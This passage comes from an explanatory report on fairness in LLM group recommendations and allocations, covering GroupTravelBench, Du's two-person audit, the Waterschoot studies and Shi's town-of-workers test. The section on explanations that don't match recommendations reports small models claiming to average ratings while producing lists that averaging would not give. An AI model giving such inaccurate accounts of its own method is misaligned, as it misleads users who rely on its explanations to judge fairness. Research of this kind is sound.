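The agents used eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and six from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model normally planned every trip three times. In the next table, "preferences found" is the share of the travellers' preferences that the agent had correctly recorded by the end. The benchmark calls this preference completeness.

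| | Average utility | Fairness | Preferences found | Valid plans | Rounds of conversation | Compromises per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | **10.50** | **54.6%** | **64.5%** | 8% | 7.3 | **0.65** |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 9.67 | 52.2% | 31% | 7% | 2.2 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 8.81 | 45.5% | 30% | **11%** | 4.3 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.43 | 49.7% | 26% | 3% | 3.3 | 0.30 |
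| GPT-5.1 | 7.19 | 47.9% | 31% | 1% | **8.9** | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 7.03 | 42.1% | 21% | 1% | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 6.25 | 48.7% | 18% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5.72 | 47.9% | 22% | 0% | 2.3 | 0.20 |

Fairness was below 55% for every model, so on average the worst-off traveller got roughly half as many points as the best-off. Fairness also varied surprisingly little between models, from 42% to 55%, while average utility nearly doubled from the bottom of the table to the top. The fairness score measures only equality, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored slightly higher on it than GPT-5.1, which held the longest conversations, even though Qwen3-30B-Thinking hardly spoke to the travellers and found 18% of their preferences.

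Very few of the itineraries were valid, meaning that they passed all nine checks on matters such as transport, opening hours and overlapping times. Invalid plans still earned points, so Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 5.72 with almost no valid plans. The most common error was leaving out the journey between two places in the same city, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about 22 times per plan. A real group could often fix this by taking a taxi, but an itinerary that ignores travel time can also contain more activities than fit into a day. The utilities measure the itinerary as written, so they overstate the benefit some travellers would have got.

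Some models often failed to produce a plan. Qwen3.5-Plus finished only 73% of its runs, mostly because it got stuck repeating the same searches. If its fairness score counts the runs without a plan as zero, the plans it did finish have an average fairness of about 62%, above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Small differences in the fairness column therefore shouldn't count for much, even though repeated trials gave very stable averages.

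All eight models were available by May 2026. Newer models may find out more of what people want and write more workable itineraries, but these scores can't show whether they would also divide the benefits more evenly.

### From two people to six

As groups grew from two to six people, average utility rose, but fairness fell from about 75% to about 35%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 76% of the preferences in groups of two and 57% in groups of six. The other models found about 25% in groups of six.

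Cheng and colleagues attribute the rise in utility to the fact that larger groups tended to have longer trips to more cities, which gave the agent more slots to fill with things people wanted. These features are closely linked in the benchmark's difficulty levels, which depend on group size, number of days and number of cities. Every hard trip lasts at least four days and visits at least two cities. The hard level includes 77 of the 125 groups of six and none of the 90 groups of two.

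So the rise in average utility doesn't show that agents serve larger groups better, or that they raised the total by neglecting somebody. A traveller with 10 points after a week in three cities may have had a worse plan, relative to what was possible, than a traveller with 8 points after a weekend in one city. Longer trips don't always score higher, either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 9.44 points on easy trips, 11.33 on medium ones and 10.51 on hard ones, even though the hard trips were longer than the medium ones.

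Small and large groups also contain different kinds of people. In 46 of the 90 groups of two, the two people are a couple. Some of these couples are parents travelling with a toddler, but young children have no preferences in the benchmark and don't count towards a group's size. The groups of six are either college roommates or three couples. Across all the groups of six, about 12% of the possible pairs are couples.

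Cheng and colleagues deliberately made some travellers alike. The first member of each group got an independent list of preferences. Others could inherit part of an earlier member's list, and partners or close companions typically inherited the most, including preferences for budget, transport and types of attraction. Two people with similar lists tend to get similar scores from any itinerary, so some of the 75% in groups of two may reflect how the benchmark generated couples rather than how well the agent treated them.

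### How much of the fall could be chance

The min–max ratio tends to fall as groups grow, even when nobody's treatment changes. A rough calculation, not part of the benchmark, indicates how large this effect could be here.

Suppose that travellers' utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the same fraction *v* of the average at every group size. In a pair, the lower utility is on average 0.564 standard deviations below the mean and the higher one 0.564 above it. Dividing the average lowest utility by the average highest gives

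(1 − 0.564*v*) / (1 + 0.564*v*)

This equals 0.75 if *v* is about 0.253, so the standard deviation would be roughly a quarter of the average utility. In a group of six, the lowest and highest utilities are on average 1.267 standard deviations from the mean. With the same *v*, the ratio is

(1 − 1.267 × 0.253) / (1 + 1.267 × 0.253) ≈ 0.51

On these assumptions, the ratio would fall from 75% to 51% with no change in how unequally agents treat people. That 24-point drop equals 60% of the 40-point fall in fairness. Averaging the ratios themselves, as the benchmark does, gives nearly the same answer.

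The result depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose instead that agents serve most travellers equally well, but each traveller independently has a one-in-six chance of being neglected and getting a tenth as many points as those who aren't. The average ratio for pairs is again 75%, but it falls much further as the group grows.

| People | Normal distribution, same relative spread | One-in-six chance of neglect |
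|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% |
| 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 5 | 54% | 46% |
| 6 | 51% | 40% |

The second column is within about 5 points of the reported 35%. The unfairness is real, since one traveller in six is neglected and has a miserable trip, but each person's risk is no higher in a group of six than in a pair. The ratio falls because about 67% of groups of six include a neglected traveller, compared with 31% of pairs.

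Chance matters less under other assumptions. Longer trips satisfy more wishes, and if the agent satisfies each wish more or less independently, the relative spread shrinks as the number of wishes grows. If average utility is 20% higher in groups of six, the normal calculation gives a ratio of about 55%, and chance would account for only half of the fall.

Any fall beyond what chance explains has to come from a wider spread of utilities. For the figure to fall to 35% in groups of six, the standard deviation would have to be about 38% of the average, one and a half times as large as in pairs. That would be a substantial increase in inequality, though much smaller than a fall from 75% to 35% suggests. The increase could have come from the agents, the longer trips or the smaller share of couples.

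Negative utilities might also have distorted the comparison. If utilities were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 38% of the average, about one in 40 six-person groups would include someone with a negative utility. This would be more common if some travellers were neglected. Analysing the individual travellers' utilities could show how often it happened and which of the two columns in the table is closer to the truth.

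### Whether a vocal majority explains it

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because models accumulate utility "by satisfying the vocal majority". This is plausible, since some people talk more than others in a group chat, but their results don't show how much each traveller spoke or whether those who spoke more benefited more.

The benchmark also removes most of the differences in how vocal people are. Each traveller makes one opening statement and then mostly waits for questions. Travellers can ask for facts, such as the price of a ticket, and can interrupt when a proposal violates a strong preference, so those with many strong preferences have more chances to object. Otherwise, the agent largely decides who speaks by choosing whom to ask.

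In another plausible version of this explanation, the agent learns a lot about the travellers it happens to question and little about the others, then plans for the preferences it knows. The neglected travellers would then be those it didn't consult. This could be tested by comparing each traveller's utility with the share of their preferences that the agent had found.

Yang and colleagues suggest a related mechanism, that a model without a rule for settling conflicts may favour whoever uses assertive wording. GroupTravelBench is poorly suited to testing this because its travellers speak firmly about strong preferences and mildly about weak ones, and strong preferences are worth twice as many points. The scoring therefore requires an agent to give more weight to firm wording.

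Even if everyone speaks equally often, the plan with the largest total benefit can leave out the minority, as it does in the example of the museum and beach lovers. The agents had instructions to maximise the total, so this may partly explain the low fairness scores. It would explain why fairness fell as groups grew only if lopsided majorities were more common in larger groups, and the published results don't show how preferences were divided within each group.

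### Asking too few questions

A better-supported explanation is that the agents have incomplete information about people's preferences. An agent can't plan around a traveller's refusal to visit a temple without information about it, and all the models had less complete information about larger groups.

The task itself makes it harder to ask everyone about everything as the group and the number of cities grow. Each traveller's list has nine items for the whole trip, such as the budget and the forms of transport to avoid, and eight more for each city. Two people visiting one city have 34 items in total, which the agent could cover in 12 questions if it asked about three items at a time. Six people visiting three cities have 198 items, which would take 66 questions. The agent has at most 15 rounds of conversation on an easy trip and 25 on a hard one. If it asks one question per round, it has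 enough rounds for the small group but not for the large one.

Most models stopped long before the limit, however. GPT-5.1 used about nine rounds on average and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about seven, even though the models are told that travellers won't reveal their preferences unless asked. Three of the Qwen models used fewer than 2.5 rounds and found under a quarter of the preferences. Even a perfect agent would know less about a large group than about a small one, but these agents learned much less than the rules allowed.

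It is less clear how much this ignorance contributed to unfairness. In groups of six, DeepSeek-V4-Pro knew more than twice as many of the travellers' preferences as the other models, yet Cheng and colleagues report that fairness fell to about 35% across all models. Over the whole benchmark, DeepSeek's fairness score was only 2.4 points higher than that of Qwen3.6-Max, which had found less than half as many preferences. An agent that knows what people want can use that knowledge to raise the group's total benefit as well as to protect the worst-off members, and these agents had instructions to raise the total.

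The average can also hide how evenly the agent's knowledge is spread. An agent that finds 57% of the preferences in a group of six might know a little over half of what each person wants, or it might know 80% of what four of them want and 11% of what the other two want. Both give the same score for preference completeness, but the second seems much more likely to leave somebody badly off.

### More conflicts and few compromises

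Larger groups also have more disagreements. Cheng and colleagues count a conflict whenever one traveller wants or likes something that another refuses or would rather avoid. Trips have 7.5 conflicts on average, ranging from 1.8 on easy trips to 14.5 on hard ones. Food is the most common subject, and 56% of trips have at least one conflict about it.

Most of this increase comes from having more people and more cities. The bottom row of the next table shows the average number of conflicts divided by the average numbers of pairs and cities, using the benchmark's published counts.

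| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers with preferences | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Pairs of travellers | 3.3 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Cities | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Conflicts | 1.8 | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| Conflicts per pair per city | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Two travellers in a hard task are only slightly more likely to disagree about a given city than two in an easy one. This suggests that the smaller share of couples in large groups mattered less than it might have. But each person in a hard task has more companions to disagree with and more cities to disagree about, so the average traveller is involved in about 1.2 conflicts on an easy trip and 5.4 on a hard one. Even an ideal planner would therefore find it harder to give everyone a good trip, and more conflicts would leave one side disappointed.

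Kikuta (2026), in *AI Tour Meeting*, kept every group at three members and varied how much their preferences conflicted. The travellers were LLM agents, all using a small Qwen model. They discussed a day trip and voted on proposals by majority. Kikuta ran 50 meetings with similar preferences, 50 with mixed preferences and 50 with preferences that forced at least one traveller to compromise. Another model then rated each traveller's satisfaction with the final itinerary from 1 to 10.

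Average satisfaction fell from 8.9 in groups with similar preferences to 8.4 in mixed groups and 7.1 in conflicting ones. The share of travellers with a rating of 4 or lower rose from 0.7% (one in 150) to 1.3% and then 11.3% (17 in 150). In one conflicting group's meeting, two members repeatedly voted down a third member's proposals until she gave in to end the discussion, and her satisfaction with the result was only 3.

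Conflict can therefore leave more people badly off even when the group stays the same size. Under majority voting, two people who agree can overrule the third every time, so the voting rule may have caused some of the disappointment that Kikuta found. The effect may not be the same size in GroupTravelBench, where a single agent writes the plan and nobody votes.

Agents in GroupTravelBench seldom resolved conflicts by persuading someone to give way. Averaged over four of the models, 67% of trips had no successful compromise, and only 2% had two or more. About 23% of trips had no conflicts, so at least 44% had a conflict but no successful compromise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained the most compromises, with 0.65 per trip, or fewer than one for every 11 conflicts.

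Cheng and colleagues give two likely reasons for the missing compromises. Models often plan around an obvious conflict instead of discussing it, and they miss other conflicts because they never learned what both people wanted. Refusals must also be part of the reason, since nearly half of the travellers never agree to a compromise. The published counts include only successful requests, so they don't show how often travellers refused.

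More compromises would not necessarily make the plans fairer. Qwen3.5-Plus obtained the second-highest number of compromises but had the second-lowest fairness score. Fairness also depends on who compromises. An agent trying to maximize the group's total benefit has a reason to ask the person whose preferences conflict with most other people's, and that person may already be getting little from the trip. If the same traveller gives up a restaurant on Monday, a museum on Tuesday and a beach on Wednesday, each request may look reasonable, but together they can leave that traveller with almost nothing they wanted.

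## Tests in which a model picks one option for several people

The agents in GroupTravelBench had to question travellers, search for places and build an itinerary, with instructions to maximise the group's total benefit. In simpler tests, the experimenter gives a model everyone's ratings of a list of options and asks for one recommendation. This makes it easier to see how the model combines the ratings and whether it reads them correctly.

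### When two rules disagree

In an August 2026 audit, Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options. Half of the 2,000 sets of ratings were random whole numbers from 0 to 10. For the other half, Du used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and paired viewers who had rated at least five of the same films. In 600 of the 1,000 sets of each kind, the utilitarian and maximin rules selected different options. In another 200, both people had the same favourite, and in the last 200, their favourites differed but the two rules agreed.

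Du's published example is one of the conflicts:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

The utilitarian rule selects C, which the first user rates 1 out of 10. Maximin selects D, which both users rate 4, though the total is two points lower. The Nash rule would also select D, since 4 × 4 is more than 1 × 9.

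Each model received every set of ratings with each of three requests. The first asked for a joint recommendation without saying how to reach it. In the second, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to ask before recommending anything if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The third let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked for a brief explanation.

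With the plain request, the models picked an option in 93% to 98% of the conflicts. When the user kept the decision, they picked one in only one of 3,600 responses. In almost all the others, they explained which option each method would lead to and asked the user which method to use. Under the same instruction, they still picked the shared favourite in 83% to 100% of the sets that had one, so they were not simply refusing to recommend anything. When the user handed over the decision, all three models picked an option every time. The models could therefore recognise that the outcome depended on the method, but they usually settled the issue themselves unless the user raised it.

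The next table covers only the conflicts. The percentages in its first four rows are shares of the cases in which the model picked an option. Nearly all the remaining picks matched maximin.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian choice, plain request, random ratings | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Utilitarian choice, plain request, film ratings | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
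| Utilitarian choice, model chooses the approach, random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Utilitarian choice, model chooses the approach, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |
| Different answer when Du repeated the prompt | 8.0% | 20.4% | 10.0% |

### No default that all the models share

With the plain request, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always picked the utilitarian option on the random ratings, but only a little more than half the time on the film ratings. Claude Sonnet 5 picked the maximin option more often on both. Qwen 3.6 Plus leaned towards the utilitarian option, though not strongly. So not all LLMs prefer the largest total, at least when choosing for two people from a short list. All three models applied both rules perfectly when told to, so an inability to calculate doesn't explain the differences.

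When the prompt let the model choose the approach, GPT became less utilitarian on the random ratings and hardly changed on the film ratings. Claude and Qwen became more utilitarian on both. Du points out that this prompt also asked for an explanation, so the freedom to choose may not have caused the changes.

Claude and Qwen usually made the same choice when a prompt was repeated, which suggests that they favour the larger total for some sets of ratings and the higher minimum for others. If Claude had a 44% chance of picking the utilitarian option in every conflict, whatever the ratings, two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 49% of the time, but they disagreed only 20% of the time. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 48%, and the actual rate was 10%. The models could be weighing the size of one person's gain against the other's loss, as the Nash rule does, but the audit classified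 choices by only two rules, so it can't show which compromise, if any, they follow.

A similar trade-off might explain why GPT behaved so differently with the two kinds of ratings. If one film gets 5 and 3 stars and another gets 4 and 3½, the first film's total is only half a star higher. Differences that small are probably more common among real ratings, which tend to cluster, than among random numbers from 0 to 10. A model could consistently favor large totals and still not respond to such a slight advantage.

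The description of the options also had a small effect. When Du presented some of the random ratings as choices of restaurants or trips, GPT's picks differed from its original ones in about 15% of cases, compared with 8% when the wording stayed the same. Claude's picks changed little beyond their usual variation.

Du deliberately filled most of the test with cases where the two rules conflict. In many real decisions they would agree, so these shares don't measure how often a pair would get an unfair recommendation in practice. The audit still shows that the agents' behaviour in the travel benchmark poorly predicts what other models would do when they aren't told to maximise the total.

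### Mistakes that grow with the group

An agent clearly instructed to protect the worst-off can still fail if it misreads the ratings, and a larger group gives it more ratings to misread. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) tested how much this matters using 1,000 invented groups of two, four or eight people, with 5, 10, 25 or 50 options. It measured a group's complexity as the number of people times the number of options, so a model had between 10 and 400 ratings to consider.

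The prompt described one of four rules in ordinary language, and the model had to apply it. The rules were the utilitarian rule, the maximin rule, approval voting (which here counted ratings above a threshold) and Most Pleasure (which selects the option with the highest rating from any one person). An answer was correct if it included at least one option the rule would select, so the model didn't have to find every tied option.

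The four models were small open models available in early 2025, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and ran in compressed form on local computers. Phi-4, the largest, was right 83% of the time, Mistral 73%, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 both 56%. Phi-4 made almost no mistakes with up to 80 ratings, but all four models got worse from 100 onwards. A pair needs 50 options to reach 100 ratings, while a group of six needs only 17, which is a fairly normal number of restaurants to compare.

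Some of these tests vary the number of people separately from the number of options. The next table shows results for Phi-4, always with 50 options.

| People | Ratings | Correct, ratings listed by option | Correct, ratings listed by person | Correct, listed by option, with three solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 74% | 59% | 93% |
| 4 | 200 | 53% | 24% | 92% |
| 8 | 400 | 40% | 16% | 71% |

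Listing the ratings by person made the task much harder, presumably because the model had to collect each option's ratings from several places. This is a concern for agents in group chats, where preferences arrive one person at a time. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped a lot, but asking for an explanation or replacing the numbered options with film titles made little difference.

Across the four models, maximin was the hardest rule, with 58% of answers correct, compared with 62% for the utilitarian rule and 82% for Most Pleasure. A misread rating can also do more harm under maximin than under the utilitarian rule. Suppose six people rate a restaurant 8, 8, 9, 7, 9 and 1. An agent that overlooks the last rating will find a minimum of 7 and may well choose the restaurant, even though maximin is meant to protect the person who rated it 1. Under the utilitarian rule, the same mistake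 only lowers the total from 42 to 41.

Waterschoot and colleagues counted correct answers and didn't measure how much harm the mistakes did, but a rough calculation can estimate it. With 50 options and random ratings from 0 to 10, the maximin option leaves the worse-off member of a pair with 9.1 on average, and the worst-off of eight people with 4.2. A randomly picked option leaves them with 3.2 and 0.8. If an agent applied maximin correctly as often as Phi-4 did in the first column of percentages, and its wrong answers were no better than random picks, the worst-off person would get 7.6 in a pair and 2.1 in a group of eight, or 83% and 51% of what was possible. Real mistakes are probably less harmful, since a model that misses the best option may still choose a good one.

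Miscalculation is therefore a second way that a larger group can lead to less fair outcomes, even if the agent doesn't favour the total or the majority. It is less certain whether miscalculation still matters for current models. Three newer models had perfect results in Du's tests, but each case had only ten ratings, and Phi-4 was also nearly perfect at that size.

Models do better when they write out intermediate steps. Waterschoot and colleagues asked models for little more than the rule's name and the recommendation, which left hardly any room for such steps. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 pairs of open-weight models, or modes of the same model, to count up to 20 records scattered through a text. Reasoning step by step raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Accuracy still fell when a long text contained many records, and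 Shan and colleagues suggest that small errors add up. For example, a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of misreading each rating will misread at least one of 100 ratings about 10% of the time, and at least one of 400 about 33% of the time.

Stronger models have also had trouble with harder tasks. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), which tests models on financial spreadsheets, the three best of ten model configurations answered 94% of the simplest questions correctly but only 33% of the most complex ones. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on questions that required combining information from very long texts when it read them directly. It scored 70% to 86% with software that let it work through the text in steps, and the most accurate setup cost less than a third as much as direct reading.

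Those texts were far longer than a table of a few hundred ratings. Once an agent that can run code has the ratings in a table, it could also calculate every sum and minimum exactly. For current agents, the greater risk is probably that the table is wrong, for example because the agent missed a dislike that somebody mentioned once in a long conversation.

### Explanations that don't match the recommendations

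*Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, also by Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), gives reasons to doubt that people can judge a recommendation's fairness from the agent's explanation. The researchers invented 1,500 groups of four people, who rated 25, 50 or 75 numbered items from 0 to 100. Four small models had to recommend ten items to each group and explain how they chose them, but were not told to follow any particular rule.

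The researchers compared the models' lists with the lists that four rules would produce. Their measure, NDCG, equals 1 for a perfect match and gives more weight to the top of the list. They also searched the explanations for phrases that described a method. These are the results for groups with 50 items:

| | Utilitarian | Most Pleasure | Approval | Maximin | Explanations that mention averaging |
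|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | **0.81** | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 41% |
| Mistral NeMo | **0.78** | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.82 | **0.84** | 0.76 | 0.66 | 84% |
| Phi-4 | **0.84** | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 99% |
| Random list | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | |

Most lists were closest to the utilitarian rule's, but the scores for the rules differ little because an item that everybody likes does well under all of them. Every model's lists resembled maximin's least, whether there were 25, 50 or 75 items, which is more telling. These older models showed no sign of favouring the worst-off, unlike Claude Sonnet 5 in Du's audit.

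With 75 items, Phi-4's lists scored 0.81 for the utilitarian rule, although 94% of its explanations mentioned averaging the ratings. Averaging ranks items in the same order as the utilitarian rule, so the lists would have scored close to 1 if Phi-4 had averaged correctly whenever it gave that explanation. It may have made mistakes in averaging, or it may have done something else. Most of Gemma's explanations also mentioned averaging, but with 25 and 50 items its lists were closer to those of Most Pleasure, a rule that can select an item one person loves even if everybody else hates it.

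Other explanations were too vague to check. With 25 items, 76% of Llama's explanations gave popularity as a reason without defining it, as in "items that are well-liked by the group". As the number of items grew, similarity between users or items appeared more often in Llama's explanations, and diversity appeared more often in Mistral's. The items had no descriptions, so diversity could only have referred to who had rated them highly.

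Keyword matching classifies explanations imperfectly, though it agreed fairly well with the researchers' reading of 100 of them. Newer models may also describe their choices more accurately. In Du's example, GPT and Qwen picked C and explained that it had the highest combined rating, while Claude picked D and explained that it had the highest minimum. Those explanations fit the choices, but one example can't show how reliable such explanations usually are. Checking a recommendation against the ratings is safer than relying on the explanation.

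### What pairs can't show about majorities

Du's audit leaves open how the same models would treat larger groups, because two people who disagree are always one against one. In a larger group, a model might count how many people prefer each option instead of adding up their ratings. Suppose five people are choosing among three options:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three people | 7 | 5 | 6 |
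| Fourth person | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Fifth person | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Sum | 23 | **34** | 30 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 5 | **6** |

The utilitarian rule selects Q and the maximin rule selects R. A majority vote selects P because three of the five people like it best, even though it has the smallest total and leaves two people with almost nothing. A model that follows the majority could therefore treat a minority much worse than a model that maximises the total. Tests with two people can't show whether a model follows the majority, because counting their first choices produces only a tie.

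Pairs also make it hard to tell motives for fairness apart. When the two rules disagree about a pair, the maximin option has the smaller total and the higher minimum, so it also has a smaller gap between the two people. Claude's choices could therefore reflect either concern for the worse-off person or a dislike of inequality. With three people, these motives can conflict. For example, ratings of 3, 3 and 10 have a higher minimum than ratings of 2, 8 and 8, but also a larger gap between the highest and lowest.

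A model that protects the worse-off member of a pair may not protect one person out of six. In the earlier example of a lopsided plan and an even one, the Nash rule stopped choosing the even plan once the group reached six. A model that balances gains against losses in a similar way could look fair in Du's test and still leave out one member of a larger group.

*Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) raises the possibility that LLMs give too much weight to a group's dominant opinions. The explanation study didn't really test this, because it sorted its groups of four by the average difference between members and didn't single out groups in which three people agreed and one dissented. How closely the recommendations matched the rules differed only slightly between groups whose members had similar ratings and groups whose members had different ones.

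Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in multi-user settings. Their tests check whether a model follows rules that the experimenters have already fixed, such as giving priority to a manager's instructions or finding a meeting time that suits all the required attendees, so they don't fill the gap either. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work.

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, showed 284 people invented groups of five with a restaurant recommendation for each group. The members of a group either had similar tastes, all had different tastes, split into two camps, or agreed except for one person. The participants' fairness ratings depended strongly on the type of group. The method that produced the recommendation had no clear effect overall, but its effect varied significantly between types of group, so a method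 that seems fair for one type may seem less fair for another. The participants were judging recommendations for other people, and might have been less forgiving if they had been outvoted themselves.

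## Tests in which a model divides goods or work among people

Dividing goods among people gives a model far more possibilities than choosing one restaurant for a group from a short list. There are about 30 billion ways to share 15 goods among five people. Division also leaves more room for fairness, because a person who doesn't get the piano can get the car instead. Researchers have tested models as employers who hand out work, planners who divide goods, and recipients who judge their own share.

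### A town with twelve workers

Shi and colleagues cast the allocating model as the mayor of a small town and 12 smaller models as its workers. The workers, which have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, answer maths problems and research questions. Only the chosen worker earns a commission, whether or not its answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the mayor can give the question to another worker. Each run has 50 questions and takes about 100 assignments. Shi and colleagues prepared 63 sets of questions, choosing each set so that the same workers tended to do well throughout.

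The mayor's instructions were to allocate work "fairly and efficiently". After every assignment, it received each worker's record, the overall return (questions solved divided by the cost of computing time) and the Gini coefficient of the assignments. The agents in the travel benchmark were instructed only to maximise the total.

The next table shows six of the 20 models and four simple rules. Fairness is again 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so a town scores 0.5 if six workers share all the work equally and the other six get none. The combined score is fairness times return, calculated for each run and then averaged, so it differs slightly from the product of the two columns.

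| | Fairness | Return | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.64 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: any worker at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | **0.96** | 38.9 | **36.5** |
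| Rule: one of the few workers with the best returns | 0.25 | **122.2** | 31.2 |
| Rule: one of the six workers with the best returns | 0.53 | 34.3 | 17.0 |

### Inequality that bought little

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are utilitarian by default, and they repeat this in the version that appeared in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. "Productivity first" would be a better name for the default, because favouring the best workers increases the town's output for its money but not the workers' total welfare. The benchmark defines a worker's welfare as the number of tasks they receive. Every assignment therefore adds one to the total whoever gets it, and giving all the work to one person produces the same total as sharing it equally. Wrong answers even raise the total, because they lead to another paid attempt.

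The models divided work very unequally without getting the most out of the workers. A rule that assigned tasks only to the few workers with the best returns reached a return of 122, while the models averaged 54 and none reached 70. Grok 4's return was only 3% higher than that of random assignment, and its fairness was about a quarter lower. Fifteen of the 20 models had a lower combined score than random assignment, and none matched the rule of picking the worker who had received the fewest tasks.

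The combined score weights fairness against return arbitrarily, so it is useful to compare the models on the two measures separately. Suppose a mayor uses the high-return rule for half of the assignments and the fewest-tasks rule for the other half. Fairness would be about 0.6. If equally many questions were solved under each rule, the return would be about 59, and no model in the benchmark did better on both measures. However, the workers with the best returns may be fast rather than accurate. If half as many questions were solved under the high-return rule as under the other, the return would be about 50, close to what DeepSeek-V3 achieved with the same fairness. Most of the other models would still look more unequal than their returns required.

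Reputation explains part of this. At the start of a run, the mayor sees a table of the workers' scores on standard tests of maths, science and reasoning. The table omits cost, so a large, accurate worker looks attractive even if a smaller one solves more questions for the money. Shi and colleagues correlated the number of tasks each worker received with its initial scores and with the returns it went on to achieve. For Grok 4, the correlation was 0.88 with the initial scores and 0.26 with the returns. For GPT-4o, it was 0.55 and 0.80. A mayor that assigns tasks by initial scores and ignores returns can divide the work very unequally without getting much more done. Models that ranked highest on a popular chat leaderboard tended to rely more on the initial scores, and GPT-5, which ranked near the top of that leaderboard, came last in this test.

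Letting the mayor reassign failed questions may also have added to the inequality. A mayor has good reason to send a difficult question to a stronger worker after each failure, but every extra attempt gives that worker another task.

### Pressure and short answers

To test how easily these habits could be changed, Shi and colleagues added four kinds of persuasion to the instructions for ten of the models. They promised rewards for equal distribution, threatened penalties for inequality, cited evidence that equality is the norm, or presented fairness as a value in itself. Rewards and threats each raised average fairness by 0.08 and lowered return by 6 to 7 points. Citing evidence and appealing to values raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03.

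Some models changed much more than average. Under threat, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose by 0.23 and its return fell by 18 points. But no model's fairness rose above 0.78 under any of the four prompts, so even a mayor promised a reward for equality shared work less equally than random assignment does. The highest combined score, 34.7 for DeepSeek-V3, was also below that of the fewest-tasks rule. A model can equalise the number of tasks just by checking who has had the fewest, so the models were evidently still giving weight to something else, as their instructions to be efficient allowed.

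Shi and colleagues also limited nine models to shorter explanations, down to a single sentence, and report that models become more utilitarian when they "think less". Inequality rose for most of them. DeepSeek-V3's Gini coefficient went from 0.41 to 0.58, but its return rose only from 53.7 to 54.9. Four of the nine models had lower returns with one-sentence explanations than without a limit, and Hunyuan-TurboS's return fell by about a third while its inequality rose. A shift towards utilitarian or productivity-first choices should have raised returns, so careless allocation seems at least as good an explanation.

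These figures may also be noisy. OpenAI's o3 wrote answers of the same average length with and without the limit, but its return still fell by a fifth.

### Why the largest total guarantees nothing

In earlier tests for *Don't Try This at Home*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods "in the fairest way possible". The groups had two to eight people and five goods per person, with 200 cases for each group size. Each person's value for each good was a random whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers also used 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, where people spread 1,000 points over the goods they want to divide. The models had to give only the division, without writing out any reasoning.

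Cookson and colleagues measured how close each division came to EF1, the standard under which people ignore one good in somebody else's bundle. For every two people, they divided the value one person puts on their own bundle by the value that person puts on the other's bundle without its best good. The lowest of these ratios, capped at 100%, is the division's EF1 level. At 40%, at least one person values their own bundle at 40% of somebody else's, even after ignoring the best good in the other person's bundle.

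The utilitarian rule doesn't guarantee any EF1 level. In the earlier example of ten identical vouchers, it gives Ana all of them, so the EF1 level is zero. It would still give her all ten if she valued each voucher at 1.01 points and Ben valued each at 1.

Bundles tend to even out when values are random and independent, and on such values the utilitarian divisions came much closer to EF1 than on the real cases. A likely reason is that real people often agree about which goods are valuable. Suppose Ana and Ben inherit four things and divide their points like this:

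| | Piano | Car | Painting | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 500 | 400 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben | 450 | 350 | 100 | 100 |

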